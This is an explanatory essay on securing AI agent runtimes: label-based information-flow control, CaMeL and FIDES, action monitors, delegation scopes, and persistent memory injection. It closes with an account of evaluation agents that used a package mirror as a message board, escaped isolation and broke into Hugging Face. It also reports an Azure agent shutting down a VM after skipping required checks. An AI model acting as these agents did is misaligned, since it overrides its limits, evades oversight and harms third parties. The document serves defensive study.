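Suppose the coding agent works with a public bug report, a customer's record and a source file. The company allows text labelled "outside" in the public issue tracker, text labelled "outside" or "customer" in a private support ticket, and only text labelled "source" in a branch. The agent writes a diagnosis from the report and the record, then writes the fix from the diagnosis and the source file.

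| Data | Label | Where it may go |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report | {outside} | Public tracker, support ticket |
| Customer's record | {customer} | Support ticket |
| Source file | {source} | Branch |
| Diagnosis, from the report and the record | {outside, customer} | Support ticket |
| Fix, from the diagnosis and the source file | {outside, customer, source} | Nowhere |

Even if the fix is a single line that skips empty dates and reveals nothing about the customer, it can't go into the branch, though the task was to put it there. Researchers call this problem label creep or label explosion.

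Some label creep is avoidable. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks of up to 20 tool calls, divided among several agents that kept every label they encountered. They measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. With four sensitive calls in a task of 20, sending all messages through a central agent raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. Giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents lowered the share. No arrangement stopped the creep, however, and they conclude that a usable system also needs a way to remove labels.

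Removing a label is either declassification, which releases specified confidential data, or endorsement, which lets the system treat specified untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. In the example, a developer could read the one-line fix, see that it contains no customer data and declassify it. To remove the "outside" label, the developer would have to endorse the fix, which requires judging whether the bug report had led the agent to write something harmful.

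Each removal is an exception to the policy, so the runtime has to keep it narrow. *Agent libOS* ties a release to one actor, one destination, the exact data and the versions of its sources, and allows it only once, so approval of one patch doesn't cover a later version. A digital signature could help a reviewer decide by showing who wrote a document, but it doesn't show whether the document is safe.

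Somebody also has to label the data in the first place, and most existing tools don't supply labels. *APPA* (2026) accepts such tools and assigns a label when the agent needs the data. An administrator sets in advance how permissive that label may be, so that a classifier's mistakes can't remove every restriction.

### CaMeL: write the plan before reading anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) avoids much of this trouble by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a short program. In a version of its example, a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

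1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and fetches the channel's messages. The privileged model never sees them.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the address together with a record of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities.
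5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to the plan, because the plan already exists. It could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the last two steps are meant to catch. If the policy accepts only recipients from trusted sources, the interpreter refuses the call. It also refuses when the address really is Bob's, because that address came from the same messages. Refusing legitimate calls like this is one of the main drawbacks of such designs.

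CaMeL trusts the user's request completely. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, it would have treated the malicious prompt as a legitimate instruction and included it in the plan, and only the policies on individual calls could have stopped it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) also describes leaks that involve no forbidden data flow. If a plan reads a secret number and fetches a harmless page that many times, anyone who can read the page's access log can learn the number by counting the visits.

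The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where testers plant injections. Tallam and Miller put CaMeL's completion rate at 67%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing much better security than several prompt-based defences and tool filtering, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

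### FIDES: hide the text and keep planning

A plan written in advance works badly for some tasks. If a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar, the right steps depend on what is in the emails. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which hides risky data in variables so that the planning model can still work step by step.

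1. The planner requests the emails. Their text has an untrusted label, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner sends the variable to a quarantined model and asks whether there is a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into a second variable.
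5. The planner calls the calendar tool with the second variable, and the policy engine checks the labels before the call runs.

An attacker who controls an email can change a yes-or-no answer drawn from it, but can't fit an instruction into one bit. FIDES therefore includes the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. The planner may also read a variable in full, but the planner's whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy engine blocks all later consequential actions.

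FIDES uses two main policies. The first allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it came from trusted data. The second allows data to go only to people who may read all of its sources. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may receive a text based on both. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of a call, such as requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the body.

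Costa and colleagues tested an ordinary agent and FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, with and without policy checks. The completion rates below are simple averages over the four environments.

| Agent | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, checks off | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES, checks on | 50% | 0 |

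The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding data recovered some of the work that they would otherwise have blocked. Much of the work was still lost, especially in banking and Slack, because over 40% of their tasks depend on data the agent has to read first, compared with 5% in the office environment. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, the lead of FIDES over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 percentage points to 16. Both models are now old, so the completion rates probably understate what the design can do today.

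The zeros are better evidence that the enforcement works when the labels are correct than that a company will get its labels right. The researchers labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which nobody can do for attacks that haven't happened yet. They also left out attacks that only changed some text without redirecting the agent or leaking anything, such as an email that makes the agent write an empty summary.

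The outcomes can be odd. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the planner used only the amounts, flagged a large one as suspicious and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the planner had read nothing untrusted.

Completion rates may also understate the benefit of these designs, because they don't show how often a person must approve an action. An agent without labels would normally need approval for every consequential action, but one with labels needs it only for calls that break the policy. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) therefore counted approvals across the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48, one with labels about 32,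 and FIDES about 19, at similar completion rates. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 24% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues' own design, PRUDENTIA, reached 59% by giving the planner the labels and policies so that it can choose actions the policies allow. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse data before the planner reads it. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Kolluri and colleagues did not offer declassification in the same way, because whether private data should be released depends too much on the situation. They based their counts on the assumption that people approve legitimate actions and refuse malicious ones, which approval fatigue makes doubtful.

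### What the 2026 successors add

CaMeL checks each call when the plan reaches it, which can be late. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent may disconnect a computer from the network only with the incident team's approval. If the plan lacks the approval step, CaMeL discovers this at the end of a long investigation. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a finite set of states and checks all routes through it before any tool runs. The rule in this case is

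Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation)).

If a route breaks the rule, the checker returns that route and the model revises the plan. The method approximates loops, so it can reject safe plans.

Agents that operate a screen face a different attack, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. The paper describes plans with branches prepared in advance for whatever might appear on the screen. A fake button can lead the agent down a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) gives each branch its own permitted destinations and tools. If the task depends on a critical value that no trusted source can supply, the agent asks the user for it before the plan is final.

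FIDES also leaves a gap that *SPA* (2026) tries to close. FIDES stops an agent from copying secret data into a message, but the agent can still reveal something about a salary by sending a harmless message only when the salary exceeds some amount. In SPA, every step inside a branch inherits the label of the condition that led there, so the runtime would treat the harmless message as confidential. This is more secure, but it brings back label creep in another form. Costa and colleagues had rejected such a strict guarantee for FIDES because it would rule out too many tool calls.

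*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified gate based on CaMeL's principle on agents that run shell commands, and it hardly changed the attackers' success rate. Another control, Progent, cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured. The simplified gate lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model, so the test doesn't show how well the full design would work. It does suggest that the approach works better with tools whose meaning is clear, such as "send message", than with a shell, where one command can do almost anything.

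### The virtual machine that should have stayed on

None of these methods can determine whether a permitted action is wise. Microsoft had instructed its Azure SRE Agent to deallocate virtual machines (shut them down and release their hardware) only after completing five safety checks. Once, the logging service failed when the agent had completed three of the checks. The agent should have stopped and called a person, but it found a similar case in its memory in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

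The agent had the authority to deallocate machines. Nobody had attacked it, and it had stolen no credential and leaked no data. Microsoft found that it had acted through a path that the approval policy didn't intercept, so this was partly a failure of complete mediation. If the policy had covered that path, a person would have reviewed the decision, but they would still have needed to notice that two checks were missing.

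In production, Microsoft now lets the agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. These rules are safe but crude, since restarting a spare test machine needs the same approval as restarting one that customers depend on. Microsoft wants to replace them with an independent guard, outside the agent's reasoning loop, that scores each proposed action on the combination of the operation, its target and the evidence for the action.

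| Operation | Target | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Disposable test machine | Monitoring confirms it stopped responding a minute ago | Proceed |
| Restart | Machine that runs customer payments | The same | Ask a person |
| Deallocate | Disposable test machine | Two of five checks missing | Ask a person |

Tallam and Miller propose a simpler scheme for CaMeL, in which reading needs no approval, changes within the user's own workspace may need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions need strong approval. The scheme sorts actions mainly by operation, so it would have stopped the deallocation only if somebody had classed it as irreversible. It would also treat a well-supported shutdown the same as a reckless one.

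Microsoft is still building the guard and calls this layer the "least settled" part of its design. If a model produces the score, the security claim depends on that model's error rate, and the guard has all the problems of using a model as a monitor. The guard should also get the results of safety checks directly from the monitoring systems, because an agent that reports its own checks can report one that never ran.

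A fixed rule could handle much of the virtual-machine case without any score. The monitor could refuse to deallocate a machine unless it finds five successful results from the past few minutes in a log that the agent can't write to. When the logging service failed, the monitor would have refused because the results were missing. The guard would then need to judge only questions that a rule can't settle, such as how much a particular machine matters to the people using it.

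## What changes when many agents share one runtime?

Most of the policies described so far govern one agent working on one task. Agents that share a task can pass information and authority to one another, so policies that are safe for each agent may not be safe for the group.

Suppose a company splits the bug fix among three agents. An investigator reads crash reports and customer records to find the cause, a programmer writes the fix, and a reporter posts updates on the public issue tracker. An orchestrator starts them, decides which one works next, retries failed steps and passes results between them.

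### Coordinating work and authorising it

An orchestrator coordinates agents by deciding which agent should do what, and in what order. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether a particular action may happen at all. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that an orchestrator that only coordinates can't guarantee that every action is authorised.

Once the orchestrator has handed out the plan, each agent turns its share into tool calls by itself. A programmer agent might retry a failed step with a different tool, which nobody planned. If the orchestrator crashes, the agents may carry on with an outdated plan, whereas a security check should block all actions when it fails. The orchestrator's log also lists only what it planned, so it can't show whether a rule allowed a given action.

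This is correct, but partly by definition, because the orchestrators in Fatmi's model have no control over individual tool calls. Some real designs give the orchestrator that control. CaMeL's interpreter, for example, runs the plan and checks each call before making it. Fatmi's own architecture also lets an orchestration framework contain the check, if no tool can run without that check. An orchestrator can therefore be the enforcement point if it is ordinary software and the agents have no other path to their tools.

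If the orchestrator also acts as the security monitor, the trusted computing base (TCB) may grow to include its code for scheduling, retries and messages. Combining the two jobs is a bad idea when the orchestrator is itself a model, because it reads reports from every other agent, and any of those reports may contain planted text. It is safer to have a separate monitor that every agent, including the orchestrator, has to go through.

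Faramesh is a monitor of this kind. It converts each proposed action into a standard form, so two differently worded requests for the same deployment get the same decision. A tool runs only if it receives a signed permit for exactly that action. This also helps when several agents independently decide to do the same thing, such as refunding a customer. In Fatmi's test, 64 workers sent a million copies of one request, and the action never ran twice. None of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded.

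Fatmi ran these tests on one machine, with tools built to demand a permit. A company would have to make all its real tools demand one too. Even in the test set-up, the monitor kept control of 99.93% of attempted executions, by Fatmi's measure. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests.

### A leak made of permitted actions

A monitor that checks every action can still miss a leak if it evaluates each agent separately. Suppose that, in keeping with least privilege, the investigator may read customer records but can't post anywhere, and the reporter may post publicly but can't open customer records. A line planted in a crash report could lead the investigator to put a customer's phone number in its message to the reporter, which then includes the number in its next public update.

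| Step | Decision when checking each agent singly | Decision when checking the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator reads a customer record | Allowed, since it may read records | Allowed, and the monitor notes that the session has read private data |
| The investigator messages the reporter | Allowed, since they work together | Allowed |
| The reporter posts an update | Allowed, since it may post | Refused, because the session has read private data |

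Every decision in the middle column follows the policy. The leak requires two permissions, and each agent has only one, but the message lets the agents combine them. To catch the leak, the monitor needs a record that covers all the agents working on the task.

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, measured the effect of such a record using 500 financial requests, each acceptable on its own. A checker with no memory approved all 500. A checker that used the same scoring but also considered recent requests approved two, escalated the next few and refused the rest.

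Fernandez's checker kept a separate count for each agent, however. When *N* agents made the same kind of request for one shared resource, each got its own two approvals:

total approvals = 2*N*.

Fernandez counts this as a success because the total grows only in proportion to the number of agents. That growth is less reassuring if an attacker controls an orchestrator that can start more agents, since 100 agents would get 200 approvals. A limit that protects a shared resource should count all requests for that resource, whichever agent makes them. But counting can also be too broad. An earlier version of the protocol added up an agent's requests across unrelated jobs, so frequent harmless work in one job led to refusals in another.

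### Authority that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, combines a session-wide record with a rule for delegation. An agent's scope *S* has four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions that are forbidden (*X*). When one agent delegates to another, the monitor combines the parent's scope (1) with the limits of the helper's role (2):

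S(child) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The helper gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, along with every prohibition from either. Its authority therefore never exceeds the orchestrator's, which is usually written S(child) ⊆ S(parent). An orchestrator that may not post publicly can't get around that limit by starting a helper whose role includes posting. The rule also means an orchestrator's scope must include everything its helpers need. In the bug-fix example, it must include reading customer records and posting publicly, so the orchestrator is the most dangerous agent for an attacker to take over.

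Muruaga also proves a theorem about blast radius. The company gives each resource a value between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could cause, and gives each session a damage budget. An agent's blast radius is the set of resources in its scope that it can still afford:

BR(agent) = {r in R : blast(r) ≤ budget − amount spent}.

By the theorem, BR(child) ⊆ BR(parent). A helper's resources are a subset of its parent's, its budget is no larger, and the amount its parent has used counts against it. Suppose the budget is 1.0 and the orchestrator has used 0.4. A new helper can then use only resources rated 0.6 or lower, so it cannot use a production database rated 0.8, even if its role includes that database.

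The theorem doesn't guarantee a smaller blast radius. A helper with the same role as its parent may be just as dangerous. The theorem also compares each helper only with its parent, and an orchestrator often starts several helpers at once. Together they can still reach only resources within the orchestrator's scope, but the theorem doesn't limit their total spending. Unless all the helpers draw on one shared account, ten of them could each spend the same remaining budget, much as Fernandez's agents each got two approvals.

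A second theorem shows that if every harmful outcome requires at least one pair of action types on the forbidden list, no permitted sequence can produce a harmful outcome, because the monitor blocks whichever action of the pair comes second. Some leaks involve no forbidden pair. For example, an agent may read a secret, write it to a file and then send the file to a colleague. Muruaga's monitor can also forbid longer ordered sequences like this one.

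Both theorems assume that the attacker may fully control one agent but can't compromise the monitor, its keys or its log, and can't operate across sessions. The second theorem also assumes that the forbidden list is complete and stays fixed during the session. The monitor must also handle requests one at a time, because otherwise two agents could complete a forbidden pair before it records either action.

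The list of forbidden pairs must be complete, which is hard to achieve. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions, removing a single pair raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. Muruaga also allows a forbidden pair if the user's declared task explicitly authorises both actions. The bug fix requires reading a customer record and posting a public update, so a developer who declared both would reopen the leak in the table. Without this exception, the reporter couldn't post even a harmless update. Labels on the data could be more precise, letting an agent post if it had never received anything derived from the record.

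Muruaga tested the design assuming that an attacker already controlled the model. In AgentDojo, the test harness inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. In InjecAgent, Muruaga checked whether the monitor would refuse the attacker's call, given the agent's earlier actions.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the monitor | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
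| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating bookings, payments and the like | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The monitor works best against theft, which usually takes two steps, and worst when a single permitted action causes the harm, because there is no combination of actions to forbid. A separate check against the user's declared task stopped many of the destructive and manipulative actions in AgentDojo. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same type of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event.

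The monitor reduced the task completion rate on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. Progent, a tool for restricting an agent's privileges, also blocked every attack in a matched comparison and had a similar completion rate. These benchmarks mostly test one agent using tools, so the evidence about delegation comes mainly from the theorem and from 99 scripted scenarios with chains of two to eight delegations. Every scenario had the expected result.

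Muruaga also designed attacks specifically against the monitor, which blocked 23 of the 24 variants that aimed at a forbidden outcome. The one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it out in another.

### Controlling which agents may talk

Muruaga's design assumes that one monitor governs every agent in the session. Agents that belong to different people need some other way to decide who may contact whom. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, leave this to each agent's owner. If Alice's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's, it works as follows:

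1. Bob registers his agent with a central service called the Provider. He supplies a batch of one-time keys and a contact policy, which might give Alice's calendar agent up to 15 keys.
2. Alice's agent asks the Provider for access. If Bob's policy allows it, the Provider returns the address of Bob's agent and one key.
3. The two agents use the key to establish a shared secret. Bob's agent then issues a token that only Alice's agent may use, with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
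4. Alice's agent attaches the token to each message. The messages go directly to Bob's agent and never pass through the Provider.

With 15 keys and ten requests per token, Alice's agent can send at most 150 requests before Bob has to renew its allowance. Bob can also block the agent earlier, though a token it already holds may work until it runs out. In tests with three kinds of task, the protection added only 0.165 seconds to jobs that took between 28 and 365 seconds.

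SAGA controls whether two agents may talk, while *Bounded Agents* controls what they may do and in which combinations. If the investigator and the reporter were on each other's contact lists, SAGA would let the message with the phone number through, because the Provider doesn't see messages and a valid token carries no information about their content. In their 2026 conference presentation, Syros and colleagues list defending against prompt injection as a non-goal. They also report formal proofs that agents are authenticated and that their communication stays secret, but neither property helps if the authenticated agent has already followed a planted instruction.

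In the original tests, seven of eight hostile agents failed to get access. The eighth had a valid token and could communicate until the token expired or ran out of requests. Syros and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who takes over a legitimate agent can use its existing tokens and may contact any agent that accepts it. A limit of 150 requests helps against an agent that extracts data slowly, but an attacker may need only one request to plant an instruction.

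Both designs also depend on a central component that every agent trusts. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what happens if an attacker controls parts of SAGA's Provider. The attacker could register users without verifying that they were real people, hand out extra keys, or quietly ignore an owner's request to shut down an agent.

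One remedy is to run several copies of the Provider and require enough honest copies to agree on each operation. Laws and colleagues found that this reduced throughput to about 1% of SAGA's for the most common requests. Monitoring the Provider's logs kept about 95% of the throughput, and having agents send it test requests kept about 85%, but these methods detect misconduct instead of preventing it. A company could reserve the slower, preventive protection for its most privileged agents. Laws and colleagues found that response time could then increase by as little as a factor of two. This seems a sensible compromise for a runtime with many agents, although it depends on correctly deciding which agents are privileged.

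### When a helper's report seems too trustworthy

A helper can keep untrusted text away from the agent that started it, as the quarantined models in CaMeL and FIDES do. If the programmer needs to know which version of a package fixed a bug, it can have a helper with no other tools read the project's web page and return only a version number. An attacker who takes over the helper can make it return the wrong number, but can't make it push code or read a password file.

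The benefit shrinks if the helper returns free text. Suppose the page contains a false notice that the package has moved to a new address, and the helper reports, "The fix requires installing the package from this address." The programmer now has a plain recommendation from a fellow agent, which may lack the odd wording or hidden text that would have made the original page suspicious.

Anthropic uses the term "trust escalation" for the risk that an agent will trust a helper's output more than raw tool results because the output came from inside the system. Anthropic argues for this risk without measuring how often it occurs, but the mechanism follows from how the helper works, since its summary of an untrusted page is still based on untrusted content.

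Muruaga's design treats messages from helpers as data that can never grant the programmer new authority, but the programmer can still misuse the authority it already has by relying on a helper's report. The runtime should therefore keep the page's "outside" label on the helper's answer and restrict the answer's form as far as the task allows. A version number gives an attacker little room to mislead the programmer, and the monitor can check that it matches a published release. Some tasks need a paragraph of advice, which gives an attacker much more room.

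### Instructions that outlive a session

Agents can also influence one another without exchanging direct messages, through storage channels of the kind Lampson described. A shared file, a shared memory or a package mirror can serve as one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a package mirror as an improvised message board. A monitor that checks only direct messages misses influence through these channels.

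A record of where data came from can also miss leaks through shared state if it covers only one session. On Monday, the investigator could read a customer record and save a summary in the team's memory. On Tuesday, the reporter could read the summary in a new session and post it. Neither session contains the forbidden combination of reading customer data and posting it. To catch this, the record of where the data came from has to last as long as the data does.

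A planted instruction can persist in the same way. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what agents read at start-up comes from earlier sessions, including memories, project instruction files and the saved state of scheduled agents. The agent reads an injection in any of these again each time it starts. A shared cache can keep serving a poisoned summary after the original page is corrected. A scheduled task can be worse, because it gives the attacker a new run of the agent that nobody requested.

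Some planted instructions could also spread by themselves, if each agent that follows them copies them to a place where other agents will read them. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes this and poisoned shared memory in a catalogue of 193 threats. The catalogue was produced with AI-assisted threat modelling and expert review, so it shows which threats experts consider plausible, not how often they occur. Syros and colleagues cite several studies in which rogue agents passed malicious output to other agents.

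Anthropic discovered by accident that a malicious prompt could reach its agents through Slack. After a phishing exercise, staff shared the working prompt in a Slack thread to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the text.

A simple calculation shows why the number of agents matters. If each copy of an instruction reaches *k* agents, and a fraction *p* of them follow it and pass it on, each copy produces on average

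new copies = *k* × *p*.

An instruction tends to spread among agents if each agent that passes it on leads, on average, more than one other agent to do the same, and to die out if the average is below one. If 5% of the agents that read it pass it on, it tends to spread when each message reaches more than 20 agents. If only 0.1% do, each message has to reach more than 1,000. The average can mislead because agents that run the same model are likely to fail on the same text, so a particular instruction may affect almost none of them or almost all of them.

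### The cost of keeping memory clean

Separating tasks is the surest defence against injected instructions that persist. If every task starts with an empty memory and its own files, nothing planted in one task can reach the next through them. But an agent that maintains software for months is useful partly because it remembers which fixes failed and why. If its tasks were completely separated, it would have to rediscover this each time, and several agents might repeat the same investigation. A company can instead separate memory by project or customer, which keeps more of the benefit but lets an injection spread within each group.

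Expiry limits how long an injection lasts. If the runtime deletes memories after 30 days, a planted one should disappear within a month, along with any useful lesson of the same age. A weekly job that rewrites the agent's notes can defeat the limit by giving old text a new date. The runtime therefore has to count the 30 days from the date of the original source, so it must track that source through every summary.

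Provenance labels can do this, but label creep gets worse the longer a system runs. One public bug report can put the "outside" label on a summary that also draws on 50 trusted notes. Eventually most of the memory may be too restricted to use for any important action. Keeping a separate summary for each source avoids some of this, but the agent loses the connections between sources, which may be the most valuable part of its memory.

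People can review notes and remove labels, but this work grows with the number of agents. Nguyen and colleagues note that an operation split among five agents can produce five approval requests, none of which may show the whole sequence. Muruaga's completion rates come from short synthetic tasks, so they don't show how much such controls would hinder work over several months.

An easier compromise is to give stricter protection to state that can trigger actions than to ordinary notes. Agents could write observations freely, but only an authorised person could change standing instructions, scheduled tasks or shared settings. An agent might still save a false note that failures in the payment tests are harmless, and another agent might rely on it, but a release rule outside the model would still require those tests to pass.

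## How did a real runtime fail in 2026, and what does the failure show?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a shared package service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, on a test of hacking skill. Instead, hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes the intended boundary, how it failed and what staff noticed during the incident.

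### The boundary OpenAI intended

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to attack a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a string called a flag as proof. OpenAI uses such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be before choosing safeguards for release, so it ran this one without the classifiers that normally block hacking.

That left the environment to contain the agents. Their containers had no direct internet access and fetched software packages through the internal mirror. The mirror was Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own infrastructure. OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same login credential for it.

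In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". That was true only if Artifactory did nothing for an agent except deliver packages, so a large, general-purpose product had become part of the trusted computing base (TCB). Artifactory was also poorly suited to keeping agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They point out that Artifactory doesn't isolate its users' activity, so agents could see which packages others were fetching before they had exchanged any messages.

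### From a note in May to the intrusion in July

The trouble began during training on 12 May, two months before the intrusion, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent in another container might have the file and left a note in Artifactory's storage asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. The shared credential let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

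| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory | Nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team noticed messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Nothing |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
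| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | OpenAI opened an incident and took the service offline |
| 6–7 July | Tried old routes to the internet, which failed | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
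| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two cases, told Hugging Face and then the public |

By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that day that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. A week later, the leaders handling the outage didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

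The July rebuild removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaws OpenAI knew about. Within about a day of the restart, agents found another way to make Artifactory send requests for them. They could no longer post notes as before, so they created folders and wrote messages in the folder names.

Once online, the agents collected Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the public internet. They used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and gain full control of at least one machine. They also copied four private code repositories. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which had failed. It found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or software, and the only customer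 content they had opened was five datasets.

OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible for the attack. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). It made the connection on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service.

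### Why the agents kept looking for a way out

None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. The ratio of the two rates is

(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47,

so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved. Some of the tasks were impossible, because the vulnerability an agent had to use couldn't produce a working attack. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this, and the agents rarely gave up.

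Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to find the board. This makes sense if an agent tries the intended route first and looks for others when that fails. Builders should therefore expect attempts to cross the boundary to happen mostly on broken tasks, and should include tasks that nobody can complete when they test it. Tests that use only tasks the agent can finish would miss most of these attempts.

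OpenAI had also unintentionally trained the behaviour. An internal research model, never intended for release, drove most of the attack. Part of its training took place while the message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one of the training runs behind this model, agents increasingly probed their environment and shared data through unauthorised channels. Some earned rewards for tasks they finished this way, and the training then made the behaviour more common. A leaky runtime is worse in training than in ordinary use because the model can learn to look for leaks and keep doing so in its next environment.

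### Which principles failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to incomplete mediation. That is the most important failure, but the technical report contains evidence of at least three others.

| What went wrong | Principle | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory sent requests that the containers couldn't send themselves | Complete mediation | A check on Artifactory's own traffic, or a package store with no way out |
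| Agents in separate runs could write where others could read | Secure information flow | Separate storage for each run |
| Access meant for installing packages also allowed posting messages | Least privilege | A credential for each run that could only fetch approved packages |
| Agents with stolen cloud credentials opened new routes between internal systems and the internet | Tamper resistance | Network rules that no workload's credentials can change |

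Least privilege failed because of more than a badly chosen setting. CoSAI, a coalition that works on AI security, distinguishes an agent's ability to reach a resource from its "bounded authority", which determines what the agent may do there. OpenAI's network rules controlled whether agents could reach Artifactory, but what they could do there depended on Artifactory's own permissions. A flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials let agents turn ordinary access into administrator rights.

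Removing write access might not have closed the storage channel either. Artifactory keeps copies of packages that agents request, and other agents could see what it had stored. An agent can in principle send a message through such a cache just by choosing what to request. To prevent this, each run needs its own cache, or all runs need a fixed set of packages that no request can change.

The link between runs greatly increased the damage from the other failures. Suppose 10,000 agents work on a test and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

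1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

An average of one agent gets out when the agents are isolated from one another, but if they share a message board, an agent that gets out can tell the others how to follow. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together, the agents also reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

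### What OpenAI rebuilt

On 20 July OpenAI required all workloads in this research environment to run in microVMs and initially blocked all their outgoing traffic. It cut off access to Artifactory and later removed the service from the environment.

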